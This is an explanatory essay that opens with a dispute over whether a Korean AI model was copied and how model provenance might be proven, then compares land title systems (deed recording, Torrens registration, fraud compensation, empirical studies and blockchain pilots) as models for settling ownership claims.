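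Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, made this objection the next day at a public session in Seoul, which Digital Today covered. He showed Upstage's training logs and checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. He also argued that because the disputed parameters made up only about 0.0004% of Solar, the other 99.9996% was completely different from other models. The training records were much better evidence than this argument, because Ko's comparison didn't cover the rest of the model and so couldn't show that it was different.

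On 3 January Ko apologised for going public before checking his analysis further. In the statements quoted by The Asia Business Daily, he expressed regret about his haste but didn't say outright that the accusation was false. An AI researcher at another Korean company, Kakao, had independently concluded that Solar did not derive from Zhipu's model.

*South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions* (Yoo, 2026) described the outcome as a public apology and technical verification. But Upstage had organised the verification and supplied the records. The science minister praised the debate on Facebook without making a formal ruling.

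The ministry had some power because it ran the contest. KoreaTechDesk reported that the ministry would verify Upstage's model again before the first evaluation in January. Upstage passed the second evaluation in August, according to the Korean-language report *LG AI·SKT·업스테이지, 정부 독자 AI 기반모델 2차 평가 통과…모티프는 탈락* (최, 2026). The ministry's decisions determined who could continue in the contest, but they did not settle any legal claim that Zhipu might have had against Upstage, and Zhipu wasn't the one that had complained.

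The case partly supports the view that open evidence and reputation are enough. Upstage answered the accusation within a day, and the accuser apologised within three, much faster than a court could have ruled. But Upstage was willing to open its records, and it might have lost its place in the contest if it hadn't. A company with less at stake, or with trade secrets to protect, might deny the accusation, as Huawei did.

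### Descent is not entitlement

Ko also questioned whether Upstage had respected the licence on some published code. Upstage agreed that it had used parts of an open-source project from Hugging Face. The project's Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use the code, and Upstage corrected its notice to credit the source properly. Both sides accepted that the code came from elsewhere and only had to settle what the licence required, so they didn't need a similarity test.

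The same distinction applies to weights. If Northfield publishes its model under a licence that allows retraining, Quay can lawfully sell a retrained version, so proof of descent would not be proof of wrongdoing. A company that commissioned a model may own it even if the tests find no connection with the company's other models. If someone has merged several models, each ancestor may have a different licence, so even a complete list of ancestors would leave most of the legal analysis to be done.

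Proof that two models are related doesn't always show which came first. If two companies' models share a starting point, either company may have copied the other, or both may have started from a third company's model. *Witness Overlap* tries to identify the original within a family of related models, which would help a judge who could examine all the relevant models.

Similarity tests are least useful for the identical files that Northfield and Quay both signed, because the two match perfectly. Under model ownership resolution, whoever registered a commitment first would win, even if they had stolen the model.

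Training records might do better here. Liu and colleagues discuss proof-of-learning, in which the developer saves intermediate versions of the model and the data used to get from each version to the next. A judge can then repeat the training steps and check that they lead to the final model. The method fails if a thief changes the model even slightly, but that wouldn't matter when the files are identical. More seriously, other researchers have constructed convincing false records for less than the cost of the original training. If Northfield and Quay both produced records that passed, the judge would have to consider dated invoices for computing time, employees' testimony and any contract between the two companies.

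## How do land title systems turn conflicting claims into settled ownership?

Land title systems settle rival claims with preset rules about who keeps the land and whether the other claimant gets money. These rules vary by country. If a fraudster sells a house with a forged deed, the original owner generally gets it back in the United States, but in New Zealand the highest court of appeal has let an innocent registered buyer keep the land.

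### Rights against one person and rights against everyone

Suppose Olive owns a house and agrees to sell it to Ben. The contract gives Ben a personal right, so he can sue Olive if she backs out, but he can't sue anyone else. Olive's ownership is a property right, so her neighbour has to stay off her land even though they have no contract.

Several people can have property rights in one house. Olive may own it while a tenant has a lease, a bank has a mortgage and a neighbour has a right to use the driveway. In *Blockchain’s struggle to deliver impersonal exchange*, Arruñada (2017) argues that a modern economy depends on separating ownership from possession in this way. If only possession counted, a bank couldn't safely lend against a house that the borrower still lived in.

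This makes selling land harder, because a sale can harm people who take no part in it. If a stranger sells Olive's house to Ben, the contract may be flawless and Ben may have a good claim against the stranger, but Olive never agreed to the sale. The traditional rule is *nemo dat quod non habet*, Latin for "nobody gives what they don't have".

Arruñada argues that this is why a private contract isn't enough and a court or registry has to confirm the buyer's right. The court or registry must be neutral towards the tenant, the bank and the neighbour as well as the buyer and seller. A lawyer whom the buyer and seller chose and paid would not be neutral in this way.

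### Private deeds alone

Landowners in England and Wales once proved their title with a bundle of deeds, as the Law Commission's *Updating the Land Registration Act 2002* recalls. (The commission recommends changes to the law there.) A sale by private deeds goes roughly like this:

1. Olive shows her deeds to Ben's lawyer.
2. The lawyer checks that each seller in the chain had earlier acquired the land, going back to a deed old enough to rely on.
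3. Olive signs a new deed and hands Ben the whole bundle.

The lawyer sees only the deeds Olive chooses to show, and any deed in the chain could have a hidden defect. If each of ten deeds had a 1% chance of a defect, independently of the others, the chance that all ten were sound would be $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%. Another family might have its own chain of deeds to the same house. Nothing in Olive's bundle would reveal that, and if the family claimed the house, a court would have to choose between the two claims.

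### Recording of deeds

France and the United States record deeds in public offices. A typical sale has these steps:

1. Ben's lawyer, or a company that specialises in title searches, looks through the public files for deeds, mortgages and court claims that affect the house.
2. If the search finds a problem, such as an unpaid mortgage, Olive clears it before the sale.
3. Olive signs a deed, and Ben takes it to the office. A clerk checks its form, dates it and files it, without deciding whether Olive owned the house.
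4. If somebody later disputes Ben's title, a court decides.

The filing date can determine who wins. Suppose Olive sells the house to Ann on Monday and to Ben on Tuesday. Under *nemo dat*, Ann wins because Olive had nothing left to sell. Under a typical recording law, Ben wins if he didn't know about Ann's deed and recorded his own first. Tushnet, a legal scholar who reviewed Arruñada's 2012 book on registries, explains that an owner who fails to publicise a claim can lose the land and keep only a right to damages from the wrongdoer. That gives buyers a strong reason to record, which makes searches more reliable.

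Searching recorded deeds can still be slow. Ontario has used both deed recording and title registration. Blaney McMurtry (2020), a Toronto law firm, describes searches under the older deeds system as cumbersome and error-prone because people could file so many kinds of document. To limit the work, Ontario required a buyer to trace the chain of title back only forty years.

That limit leaves room for fraud. Landowner Law's *Divisional Court upholds Land Registry* (2013) describes how Krystal Williams tried to register a transfer from herself to herself of land in Bruce County that nobody had dealt with since 1936. She admitted she had no prior interest in it. A later buyer who searched back only forty years might have found her deed and nothing to contradict it. The Director of Land Titles froze the records and a court upheld the freeze, so even this deeds office had an official who could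 intervene.

Title insurance covers some of the remaining risk. In the United States, a buyer usually pays a single premium at purchase, and the lender requires its own policy. The insurer searches the records and excludes the defects it finds from coverage. It promises to defend the policyholder in court and to pay, up to a limit, for losses from defects it missed, including forged deeds.

### Registration of title

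Systems in which the register itself establishes ownership vary in detail, but the main steps are these:

1. When a piece of land first enters the system, officials examine the old deeds and record the owner, along with any mortgages and other rights they accept.
2. Before buying, Ben reads the current entry. He seldom needs to study the land's history.
3. Olive signs a transfer, and Ben's lawyer sends it to the registry.
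4. An official checks that the transfer comes from the registered owner and respects the other registered rights. If it doesn't, the official can refuse it.
5. The official enters Ben as the owner.
6. If a mistake in the register causes someone a loss, a public fund may pay compensation.

Robert Torrens pioneered the best-known version of this system in South Australia. QLS Proctor's *Real property* (2021) says a state guarantee of title distinguishes the Torrens version, which spread through Australia and New Zealand and into parts of Canada.

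England and Wales have a similar system. The Law Commission says an owner needs only a register entry to prove title. When it consulted on reform, it estimated that about 86% of the land was registered. English law also guarantees the register, but it gives courts and officials more room to correct a mistaken entry than the strictest Torrens systems do.

In Germany, by contrast, a buyer becomes the owner only with both a valid agreement, made before a notary, and an entry in the land register, the *Grundbuch*. If somebody forged Olive's agreement, she would remain the owner even after the registry entered Ben's name. But German law protects people who later rely on that entry in good faith. Germany has no general compensation fund like those in Torrens systems, but the state may be liable if an official was at fault.

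### A forged sale of Olive's house

Suppose Finn forges Olive's signature on a deed, sells her house to Ben for £400,000 and disappears with the money. Ben is innocent, and his name goes into the public records. Six months later he borrows £300,000 from a bank, which takes a mortgage on the house. Then Olive comes back from a year abroad.

| System | Who keeps the house? | Does the mortgage survive? | Who gets compensation? |
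|---|---|---|---|
| Private deeds | Olive | No | Nobody, unless Finn can pay |
| Recording with title insurance | Olive | No | Ben and the bank, if they have insurance |
| Registration, immediate protection | Ben | Yes | Olive, from a public fund |
| Registration, deferred protection | Olive | Yes | Olive, from a public fund, for the mortgage; Ben may need to claim from an insurer or the fund |
| English registration | Usually Ben if he is in possession, otherwise usually Olive | It depends on whether the court removes it | Normally whoever loses through the mistake, from HM Land Registry |

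Ben still owes the bank £300,000 in every case. The mortgage determines whether the bank can sell the house if he doesn't pay.

Under a recording system, Ben loses to Olive because filing Finn's forgery doesn't make it valid. He would have beaten Ann, but she could have protected herself by filing her deed before he filed his. Olive had nothing more to file, because her deed was already on record and she had never signed another.

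### Immediate protection

Under the immediate rule, Ben's title is secure as soon as he registers. The leading case is *Frazer v Walker* (1967), an appeal from New Zealand to the Privy Council, a court in London.

Alan Frazer and his wife Flora were the registered owners of a farm property in a suburb of Auckland. In 1961 Flora arranged to borrow £3,000 against it and forged Alan's signature on the mortgage. A clerk in her solicitors' office witnessed both signatures, although Flora had signed Alan's name beforehand. The lenders, the Radomskis, registered the mortgage. When Flora stopped paying, they sold the property at auction to Douglas Walker, who registered as owner and sued Alan for possession. Nobody disputed that the Radomskis and Walker had acted in good faith.

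Alan lost because the Privy Council held that registration had given the Radomskis a valid mortgage despite the forgery. They could therefore sell the property, and Walker could keep it. Lawyers call this protection indefeasibility, which *Frazer v Walker* describes as "immunity from attack by adverse claim".

The New Zealand statute didn't give this immunity to a registered owner who had committed fraud, and the Privy Council accepted earlier rulings that this meant actual fraud by the owner or the owner's agent. Personal claims against the owner also survived. For example, if Ben had promised to transfer the house back to Olive, a court could order him to do it. Her claim would rest on his promise rather than on the argument that Finn's forgery made his title invalid.

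In 1971, the High Court of Australia followed the decision, holding in *Breskvar v Wall* that registration passed title even though the transfer was void under Queensland's stamp duty law.

This rule lets buyers and banks rely on the register without investigating how the last owner acquired the property. But it can leave Olive without the home she wanted back, even if she receives its full value.

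### Deferred protection

The deferred rule protects the bank but not Ben. It goes back to an earlier Privy Council case, *Gibbs v Messer* (1891), from the Australian colony of Victoria.

In that case a fraudster forged a transfer from the owner, Mrs Messer, to an invented man called Cameron. The registry entered Cameron as the owner, and the fraudster then mortgaged the land to innocent lenders in Cameron's name. The Privy Council restored Mrs Messer's title free of the mortgage. According to the law review article *Breskvar v. Wall*, the Privy Council reasoned that a man who didn't exist couldn't have signed a mortgage.

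The judgment also contained a broader principle, set out in Alexi's *Can a forger who uses his name on a fraudulent deed obtain*. People who deal with a forger using the owner's name "do not transact on the faith of the register", so registration doesn't give them a valid title, though it does let them pass a valid right to someone else. In *Frazer v Walker*, the Privy Council treated *Gibbs v Messer* as a different kind of case and did not apply it.

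Ontario's Court of Appeal adopted the deferred rule in *Lawrence v Maple Trust* (2007). A fraudster posing as Susan Lawrence had sold her house to a second fraudster, who mortgaged it to Maple Trust. Lawrence's lawyers argued that a fraudulent document should always be void, while Maple Trust argued that a registered title should be valid immediately. The Law Times' *Ruling returns title on home to fraud victim* reports that the court rejected both positions and sided with the provincial government, which had intervened in the case.

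The court's rule distinguishes an original owner, an intermediate owner who dealt with the fraudster, and a deferred owner who acquired a right from the intermediate owner. Gowling WLG's *Ontario court revisits priorities among multiple victims of mortgage fraud* explains that only the deferred owner defeats the original owner, because the intermediate owner had a chance to investigate and avoid the fraud and the deferred owner did not. Maple Trust had dealt with a fraudster, so it lost its mortgage and Lawrence got her house back.

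In the example, Ben is the intermediate owner because he bought from Finn. The bank lent to Ben six months later, so it is the deferred owner. Olive gets the house back with a £300,000 mortgage on it and has to claim from the public fund to pay off the mortgage.

Ontario's legislature had also changed the law. Under the text quoted in practicePRO's *You can rely on the register except when you can’t* (2015), fraudulent documents registered on or after 19 October 2006 don't get registration's usual protection, but later documents that aren't themselves fraudulent keep their effect.

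The deferred rule is harder to apply when the bank's loan pays for the purchase. In 2006 a fraudster sold 88-year-old Paul Reviczky's rental house in Toronto for $450,000, using a forged power of attorney granted to a grandson who didn't exist. The innocent buyer, Pegman Meleknia, borrowed most of the price from HSBC. Reviczky recovered his title in June 2007, but the court at first left a $337,500 mortgage on the house (Aaron, 2008, *House fraud decision rocks industry*).

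HSBC argued that it was a deferred owner because it had taken its mortgage from Meleknia. In December the judge rejected this. The bank had known from the sale agreement that the seller was using a power of attorney, and its solicitor had dealt with the fraudster's solicitor without checking whether the power was valid. The bank therefore had an opportunity to discover the fraud, so it lost its mortgage. Reviczky had spent about 18 months on the dispute and more than $30,000 on legal fees.

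The ruling also left the loss with Stewart Title, a private insurer that had already paid HSBC for the mortgage and couldn't recover the money from Ontario's public fund. If the mortgage had been valid, Reviczky would have had to claim from that fund to clear it, and Stewart Title would have avoided the loss.

### English correction and compensation

English law decides who keeps the land separately from who gets paid. Registration makes Ben the owner despite the forgery, but the entry is a mistake that Olive can ask the registry or a court to correct.

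If Ben is in possession, the law usually protects him. A court can correct the register against him without his consent only if he caused or substantially contributed to the mistake through fraud or carelessness, or if it would be unjust to leave the entry unchanged. If Olive is still in possession, a court will normally restore her title unless there are exceptional circumstances.

HM Land Registry's *Practice guide 39* (2022) explains that people can receive compensation for a mistake whether or not anyone corrects it. Ben can claim if Olive gets the house, and Olive can claim if Ben keeps it. In that second case, her compensation can't exceed the value of the house when the registry made the mistake. If the house has since risen from £400,000 to £500,000, she will be at least £100,000 short of the cost of replacing it.

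The bank's position is less certain. In the High Court's *Dhillon v Barclays Bank PLC* (2019), an owner said that someone had forged her signature on a transfer to a company, which then mortgaged the property to Barclays. She argued that the mortgage should come off the register because it derived from the forged transfer. The Chief Land Registrar argued that removing it would not count as "rectification". Compensation for removing a mortgage depends on whether the removal is a rectification.

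The compensation scheme can favour careless lenders. *Swift v Land Registrar* (Court of Appeal, 2015) concerned a mortgage that a forger had taken out on the home of a Mrs Rani. The lender, Swift, accepted that the mortgage was forged, and the registry deleted it, but Swift then won compensation from the registry. HM Land Registry's *Recovering indemnity payments* (2017) argues that a simple question to the person living in the house would have exposed the fraud. In Ontario, HSBC lost its mortgage because it had failed to investigate, whereas the public registry in England compensated Swift for losing its mortgage.

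### Arruñada's theory of registries

Arruñada thinks people trying to improve land records often focus on storing documents safely, when removing contradictions is harder. If an office perfectly preserves two inconsistent deeds to Olive's house, Ben still doesn't know whom to pay.

He compares a register of rights to a legal balance sheet. A deeds office stores past transactions, from which readers must work out which rights exist now, while a register states those rights directly. He accepts that an automatic system, such as a blockchain, might take over the dating and filing of deeds if the law defined what its records proved. Reviewing each sale would be much harder to automate.

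Parties everywhere can choose their own lawyers but not their registrar. Arruñada attributes the difference to whom each serves. If Finn could choose among competing registrars, he would go to the least careful one, and Olive would have no say in the choice. The whole system would then be only as good as its weakest office. Arruñada sees the same problem with notaries in countries where the parties choose them, and cites research that found lower quality and more fraud after the Netherlands liberalised the profession. On this view, a registry's monopoly exists mainly to keep it neutral, even if a single office also saves money.

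Review also depends on a short, closed list of recognised property rights, which lawyers call the *numerus clausus*. Olive can sell the house, mortgage it or grant a right of way. She can also give her cousin a personal right to use the kitchen, but she can't create a new property right that requires every future owner to allow it.

The fixed list of rights makes conflicts easier to check. With $k$ kinds of right, there are $k(k+1)/2$ possible pairings, counting two rights of the same kind. Ten kinds give 55 pairings, so the law can set out which right prevails in each. If owners could invent new kinds, officials and every later buyer would have to work out how each new kind affected all the others.

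In a typical Swedish sale, as Arruñada describes it, estate agents and banks contact the registry at least five times before it approves the buyer's title, because they want to check for conflicting claims before they commit money. He uses this example to answer a criticism sometimes made of registries, that they become involved only at the end of a sale and delay it. He also points out that advertising, bargaining, inspections and credit checks take up most of the time in a sale, so faster registration might save the parties very little.

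### The case for recording and insurance

Olive would probably prefer the American arrangement, under which she keeps her home and insurance compensates Ben for his loss. Under immediate protection, Ben gets the house and Olive, who may have lived there for decades, gets money. A defender of recording can reasonably argue that money replaces a recent purchase better than it replaces a long-standing home.

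Insurance may also be cheaper than official review. Suppose review adds £200 to each sale and a failed sale causes a loss of £400,000. Review pays for itself only if it prevents at least one failure in every 2,000 sales. If bad titles are rarer than that, compensating the victims would cost less. Private insurers also have a reason to search carefully, because they lose money when they miss a defect, and dissatisfied customers can go to a competitor.

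Arruñada accepts part of this. His book, according to Tushnet's review, says registries and deed offices are expensive and not always worth the cost. It treats public demand as the best sign that one is needed and generally favours voluntary recording, especially at first. Several attempts to give people formal titles failed because owners stopped recording sales once the initial subsidy ended.

But an insurer can't fully replace a registry, because it pays its own customer without settling anyone else's rights. If an insurer finds a suspicious old mortgage and excludes it from Ben's policy, the mortgage stays in the records, where it can worry the next buyer. Insurers may also search the same history again each time the house is sold, whereas a conclusive register lets buyers ignore most of it.

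American mortgage companies created a private registry called MERS to track mortgages, but Tushnet says it lacked the controls to do so properly. Arruñada's book blames the 2008 financial crisis partly on poor public recording of land transactions. Tushnet considers this the weakest part of the book and wouldn't put recording offices among the ten main causes of the crisis.

Registers are seldom complete. Tushnet's review describes how tax authorities resist having to record their claims, while lawyers who earn money from complicated titles have reason to defend unrecorded rights. Judges may also sympathize with someone who lost out by failing to register. Each exception protects somebody but gives buyers another thing to check outside the register.

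Some places run both systems. Massachusetts has more than one kind of land register and tightly controls how owners move land between them. Without those controls, an owner could choose the system most likely to wipe out someone else's claim.

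## What does the record of land titles show about fraud, error and blockchain?

In England and Wales, where officials review transfers before changing the register, the public registry compensates people for only a handful of frauds a year. This doesn't prove that registering titles works better than recording deeds, because researchers comparing the two systems have trouble separating the effects of the legal rules from the quality of the office that runs them and from owners' reasons for choosing one system over the other. Blockchain hasn't yet replaced the officials. In four early pilots, a public office or a court still made the final decision about who owned the land.

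### Fraud payments in England and Wales

HM Land Registry paid £2,441,709 in compensation in the year to March 2026, according to its *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). Five of the 775 successful claims involved fraud or forgery, but they accounted for 38% of the money. One forged transfer cost £580,183. The previous year's figures are in the registry's *Appendices* (2025).

| Year | Claims paid | Total paid | Fraud claims paid | Paid for fraud | Fraud's share |
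|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 745 | £1,623,932 | 4 | £398,964 | 25% |
| 2025–26 | 775 | £2,441,709 | 5 | £932,886 | 38% |

These sums are small compared with the roughly £474 million the office collected in title registration fees in 2025–26. It paid about 52p in compensation for every £100 of fees, including 20p for fraud. Ordinary mistakes in register entries cost nearly as much as fraud.

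Payouts measure only compensated losses, so they leave out undiscovered frauds and attempts that officials stopped. HM Land Registry says in *The true picture of property fraud in England and Wales* (2025) that it prevented fraudulent applications against more than 300 properties, worth over £194 million, between 2020 and 2025. That figure is the value of the properties, so it overstates what the owners would have lost in cases where a fraudster wanted only a small mortgage.

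Payout figures also leave out claims that fail. In 2024–25 the registry settled seven fraud claims, valued at £1,673,000, without paying anything. That value exceeded everything it paid out that year. Some of the claimants may have been mistaken, and others may have suffered a real fraud that the scheme didn't cover. Claims also take time to settle, so the nine new fraud claims that arrived in 2025–26, valued at about £6 million, could make payouts much higher in a later year.

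The registry's protection includes a free service, Property Alert, which tells users when somebody applies to change the record of a property they are watching. More than 900,000 people have accounts. Software producers can monitor a signing log in much the same way, but the registry can also cancel a fraudulent application.

But official review is slow. At the end of March 2026, HM Land Registry had 587,000 applications waiting, and some had waited almost nine months. The law protects an applicant's interest from the day the application arrives, so the delay is less risky than it sounds. The registry also fast-tracked about 424,000 urgent applications during the year.

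### When owners choose their own system

Researchers could test whether registration causes any of this by comparing registered land with similar land under another system. But owners often choose which system to use, and their reasons can distort the comparison. If all the owners with doubtful titles registered them and none with clean titles did, the register would contain more disputes than the land outside it, even if registration had prevented many.

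Arruñada and Garoupa (2005), in *The Choice of Titling System in Land*, modelled how an owner decides. The owner can keep the deeds private, record them or register the title. Write $V$ for what the land would be worth if nobody could dispute it. The three options are then worth

$$(1-\theta_0)V, \qquad (1-\theta_1)V - R, \qquad (1-\theta_2)V - Q.$$

Here $\theta_0$, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the expected losses from title problems under each option, as a share of the land's value. Recording costs $R$ and registration costs $Q$. The model assumes that registration is the safest option and the most expensive, with recording in between.

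Suppose the expected losses are 10% of the land's value with private deeds, 4% with recorded deeds and 1% with registered titles, and that recording costs £600 and registration £2,100. Recording reduces the expected loss by 6% of the land's value, so it is worthwhile for land worth more than £10,000. Registration reduces it by a further 3% for an extra £1,500, so it is worthwhile above £50,000. Owners of the cheapest land therefore stay outside the public system, and only owners of valuable land register. Registered land would then have a higher average price because of who chose to register, which could be mistaken for an effect of registration.

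The model is not based on data, and Arruñada and Garoupa doubt that theory alone can show which system is more efficient. They also point out that recording has the advantage of letting owners buy title insurance for only the most valuable parcels, whereas a register insures every parcel on it.

### Cook County's two systems

Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, introduced Torrens registration because the Chicago fire of 1871 had destroyed nearly all its land records. From 1897 to 1996, owners could choose between registration and recording. *A Question of Title* (Miceli, Munneke and colleagues, 2008) used this overlap to estimate how each system affected the price of commercial and industrial property.

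They began with a model of what title risk costs an owner. Let $L$ be the value of the land, without its buildings and before any allowance for title risk, and let $\theta$ be the chance that somebody makes a successful claim to it. Under recording, the claimant takes the property but pays for the buildings, so the owner stands to lose $L$ and a fair insurance premium is $\theta L$. Under registration, the owner keeps the property and a public fund pays the claimant the market price of the land. That price is already a little below $L$ because of the risk, so the fair charge is lower:

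$$\text{recording: } \theta L, \qquad \text{registration: } \frac{\theta L}{1+\theta}.$$

For land worth \$200,000 with a 1% risk, the charge is \$2,000 under recording and about \$1,980 under registration. A slightly slower or more expensive registration procedure would cancel the \$20 saving. With a 10% risk, registration saves about \$1,800. Under this model, owners with doubtful titles would therefore register and the rest would record, especially in Cook County, where the registration office was understaffed and bureaucratic.

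The model assumes that a claim is equally likely to succeed under both systems. Arruñada and Garoupa criticised earlier work by members of the same team for neglecting that this likelihood differs between the systems. If officials stop bad transfers, registration lowers $\theta$, and the saving could be much larger than \$20.

For the test, Miceli and colleagues collected 2,363 sales from 1986–87 and 1990–91, of which 206 involved registered property. They handled self-selection in two stages:

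1. They estimated each property's probability of being registered, using its location, age, size and date of sale, and whether more than five registered properties lay within a mile.
2. They used that probability, instead of the owner's actual choice, to help explain the sale price, along with a correction for hidden differences between the two groups.

Registration appeared to raise the price of commercial property and lower the price of industrial property. Industrial owners seemed to have chosen whichever system made their property more valuable. But commercial owners who recorded their deeds would apparently have done better to register instead, which the researchers call puzzling.

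The estimated effects are so large that they are hard to believe. On the study's logarithmic price scale, they are 2.12 for commercial property and −2.37 for industrial property. Taken literally, registration would multiply the price of a shop by about eight and divide the price of a factory by about eleven. One possible reason is that the average property had only a 9% estimated chance of being registered, so comparing no registration with certain registration means extrapolating a long way from the data. Another is that the study uses the number of registered neighbours only in the first stage. If areas with many registered properties were more or less expensive for an unrelated reason, the second-stage estimates could include that price difference in the effect of registration.

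Cook County is therefore better evidence of how owners sort themselves between systems than of what registration is worth. *Title Systems and Land Values* (2002), an earlier study of the county by members of the same team, warned that researchers need to control for this sorting. Its theory favoured Torrens registration if other things were equal, including the office's cost and speed, which were Cook County's main weakness.

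### A lottery in Benin

In Benin, 576 rural villages applied to join a government land reform and met its conditions. A public lottery chose 300 of them, which removes the problem of self-selection when comparing them with the rest. Around 2010 and 2011, teams mapped the parcels in the chosen villages, marked the boundaries and registered the existing customary rights. The other villages kept their customary system.

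Arruñada, Fabbri and Faure (2021), in *Land Titling and Litigation*, interviewed 1,086 people in 43 of the villages, seven and ten years after the reform. People in the registered villages were between 75% and 100% more likely to report a dispute, although many economists had expected clear boundaries and written titles to reduce disputes. Most of the disputes were about boundaries and some about inheritance. The disputes were no more likely to turn violent.

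The researchers think the register gave people a reason to finish a job that the officials had started. The reform covered every valuable parcel, but its staff lacked the time to resolve the most contested cases. Suppose an owner can spend an amount $p$ on settling rival claims, and that this reduces the chance of losing the land from $\theta$ to $\theta'$. The expense is worthwhile if the land's value $V$ satisfies

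$$V > \frac{p}{\theta-\theta'}.$$

Before the reform, spending \$100 to settle a claim might have reduced the risk of losing the land from 10% to 5%, which would be worthwhile for land worth more than \$2,000. Settling a claim is cheaper after officials have identified the neighbours and marked the boundaries. If \$30 now reduces the risk from 6% to 3%, settling is worthwhile for land worth more than \$1,000. This gives owners of land worth between \$1,000 and \$2,000 a reason to go to court, while owners of more valuable land had probably settled their claims already. The data fit this explanation, because the increase came mainly from poorer households that sold little in markets.

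More litigation isn't necessarily bad if it settles who owns the land. But among people who had been in a dispute, 50% in the registered villages said the dispute was over, compared with 78% elsewhere. The difference could be due to chance, and the registered villages may have had more recent disputes.

The lottery makes this stronger evidence of cause and effect than the Cook County study, although the study had no figures for disputes before the reform and relied on what people remembered. But it compares an incomplete register with customary ownership, so it can't show whether registration is better than recording.

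Other countries had different results. Arruñada and colleagues cite a study in Ethiopia that found fewer land conflicts in the year after villagers received certificates. Officials had to resolve existing disputes before issuing a certificate, and a one-year study can't detect later disputes. Research in Mexico found fewer violent deaths after land certification, which the researchers attributed partly to politicians having less discretion over who got land.

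### How registers fail

A register that guarantees titles can run out of money. If a compensation fund collects £50 from each sale and pays £400,000 for each lost house, it stays solvent only if fewer than one sale in 8,000 leads to a loss. Arruñada and Garoupa say that frequent errors bankrupted Torrens registers in many parts of the United States, and that those places then abolished them. Graglia and Mellon (2018) explain in *Blockchain and Property in 2018* that a government that guarantees titles has to find the money elsewhere if the fund is empty. Taxpayers may then pay for careless registration.

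Courts may also stop trusting a register, even one that the law calls conclusive. The country of Georgia had such a law, but the land register's staff didn't review transfers properly, and in practice the register was one source of evidence among several. In 2017, as Arruñada recounts, Georgia's Constitutional Court removed the legal presumption that the register was accurate.

People can ignore a register. After a land reform in Kenya, owners kept transferring land under customary law, and the official record gradually stopped matching who controlled the land. A buyer who trusted the register could have paid the wrong person.

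New Zealand has tried to speed up review by automating it. Since 2009, solicitors have been able to change the Torrens register themselves through a central computer system. In 2020, Arruñada questioned how effective the automatic checks were and whether the arrangement could last, because the people who make the changes don't necessarily bear the cost of a mistake. He thought only long experience would settle these questions. Tushnet's criticism of the American mortgage register MERS suggests that private ownership doesn't guarantee good controls either.

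Most of these failures were administrative. Cook County's office was slow, Georgia's didn't review transfers properly and Benin's teams ran out of time. A recording office with the same staff might have had similar trouble. Registration itself adds the legal rule that an innocent buyer can keep the land while a fund pays the person who loses it. That rule makes administrative mistakes more serious, because a wrong entry can take away somebody's property, while in a recording system it would only add a bad document to the files.

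The low fraud payments in England and Wales probably reflect the legal rule, the administration, and careful solicitors and banks, but the figures can't separate these causes. Malberti (2013), in *An Empirical Test on the Differences between Recordation and Registration*, warns that the labels "recording" and "registration" may predict little about how a country resolves real disputes. He suggests studying France and Italy, where two kinds of register coexist within one legal system. Cook County allowed a similar comparison, but its registration office was too badly run to represent registration fairly.

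### Four blockchain pilots

A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers copy and check, so old entries are hard to alter secretly. Anyone can use a public blockchain such as Bitcoin's, whereas a permissioned one accepts only approved participants. Land records are the closest test of whether this kind of cryptography can work without a registrar.

Arruñada reviewed four projects in January 2020. None of them had tried to remove the public office completely.

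| Place | What went on the blockchain | Who kept control | Position in January 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook County, Illinois | A digital token representing the title | The county's record office | The county had no plan to replace its own records |
| South Burlington, Vermont | Contracts for a few sales | The city's record office | The office had filed a couple of paper deeds, and officials were sceptical |
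| Georgia | Notarised deeds, and hashes of title certificates | The land register and the courts | The register was using it to protect its records |
| Sweden | The steps of a sale, shared between the parties | The national land registry | Legal requirements were blocking the proposal |

In Cook County, the official report rejected a public blockchain because it used too much energy and depended too much on private intermediaries, and stated that only the county's own record was official. The pilot's organisers planned to file an ordinary deed to make their test transfer effective, but apparently never did.

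In the more ambitious Vermont project, Propy, an online property company, wanted the law to treat an entry on its blockchain as notice to everybody, whatever the city's records contained. Vermont changed its rules of evidence, and the city filed paper deeds that gave the location of the matching entry on Propy's blockchain. But Vermont's Secretary of State concluded that "blockchains do not solve any problems that the State of Vermont" had, and might create new ones, because officials would have to preserve a second set of records.

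Georgia's project had the clearest purpose, which was to help judges who distrusted the land records. The register published hashes of its title certificates on the Bitcoin blockchain so that judges could check whether anyone had later altered a certificate. But if a certificate named the wrong owner, the blockchain, like any log, would preserve that error.

The Swedish designers expected the registry to refuse fewer sales, because nobody could sign until they had entered all the required information in the program. Arruñada accepts that this could prevent clerical errors, but he argues that the most important refusals are those that stop doubtful or fraudulent sales from harming outsiders. A complete form wouldn't reveal that Finn had forged Olive's consent. The proposal would also have removed the professionals who verify the parties' identities, so the registry might have needed to review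 sales more carefully.

### Could owners do without a registrar?

Arruñada allows that a blockchain land system could, in theory, work without a registrar. Everyone with a right in Olive's house, including the bank, the tenant and the neighbour, would hold a secret key, and a sale would go through only after each of them had approved it. They would protect their own interests instead of relying on an official.

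This would work only if every right were on the blockchain and every owner guarded a key. If Finn stole Olive's key, he could approve a sale in her name, and the system would accept it. If she lost the key, she might be unable to sell her house. Many cryptocurrency owners already leave their keys with an exchange or another company, and they would probably be at least as cautious with a house. These companies would then need rules about identity checks, stolen keys and compensation, so they would face much the same problems as registries.

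Graglia and Mellon are more optimistic. They estimate that the costs of selling a typical American home can reach 10% of its price, partly because so many companies have to check and exchange the same documents. A shared record could reduce this duplication and survive a disaster such as the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, which destroyed an unknown number of title deeds. But their list of requirements starts with an accurate registry, and they quote other researchers who say blockchain "will not resolve property rights disputes" as land enters the formal system.

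They don't think officials have to clean up every record first, since that could provoke disputes that delay a new system for years. Moving the records to a better system might make contradictions easier to find. Staff could then flag the conflicting entries and hear from all sides while everyone else kept buying and selling. This is a sensible answer to messy data, but it depends on staff with the authority to correct the record.

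Arruñada is sceptical about blockchain for land, but he thinks it could make some new registries practical by lowering the cost of identifying valuable things. His examples include diamonds and detailed rights in intellectual property. Before blockchain, diamonds were so easy to move and hard to trace that dealers relied mostly on personal trust. A record that reliably identified each stone would help, but someone would still have to examine the stone and make the first entry.

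### Signatures without witnesses

A more recent English reform used cryptography more narrowly, to sign documents. In August 2025 HM Land Registry was ready to accept applications with Qualified Electronic Signatures, which remove the need for a witness. A provider first checks the signer's identity, which can involve facial recognition, and the signature makes any later change to the document detectable. Nationwide Building Society was the first lender to submit a mortgage application this way.

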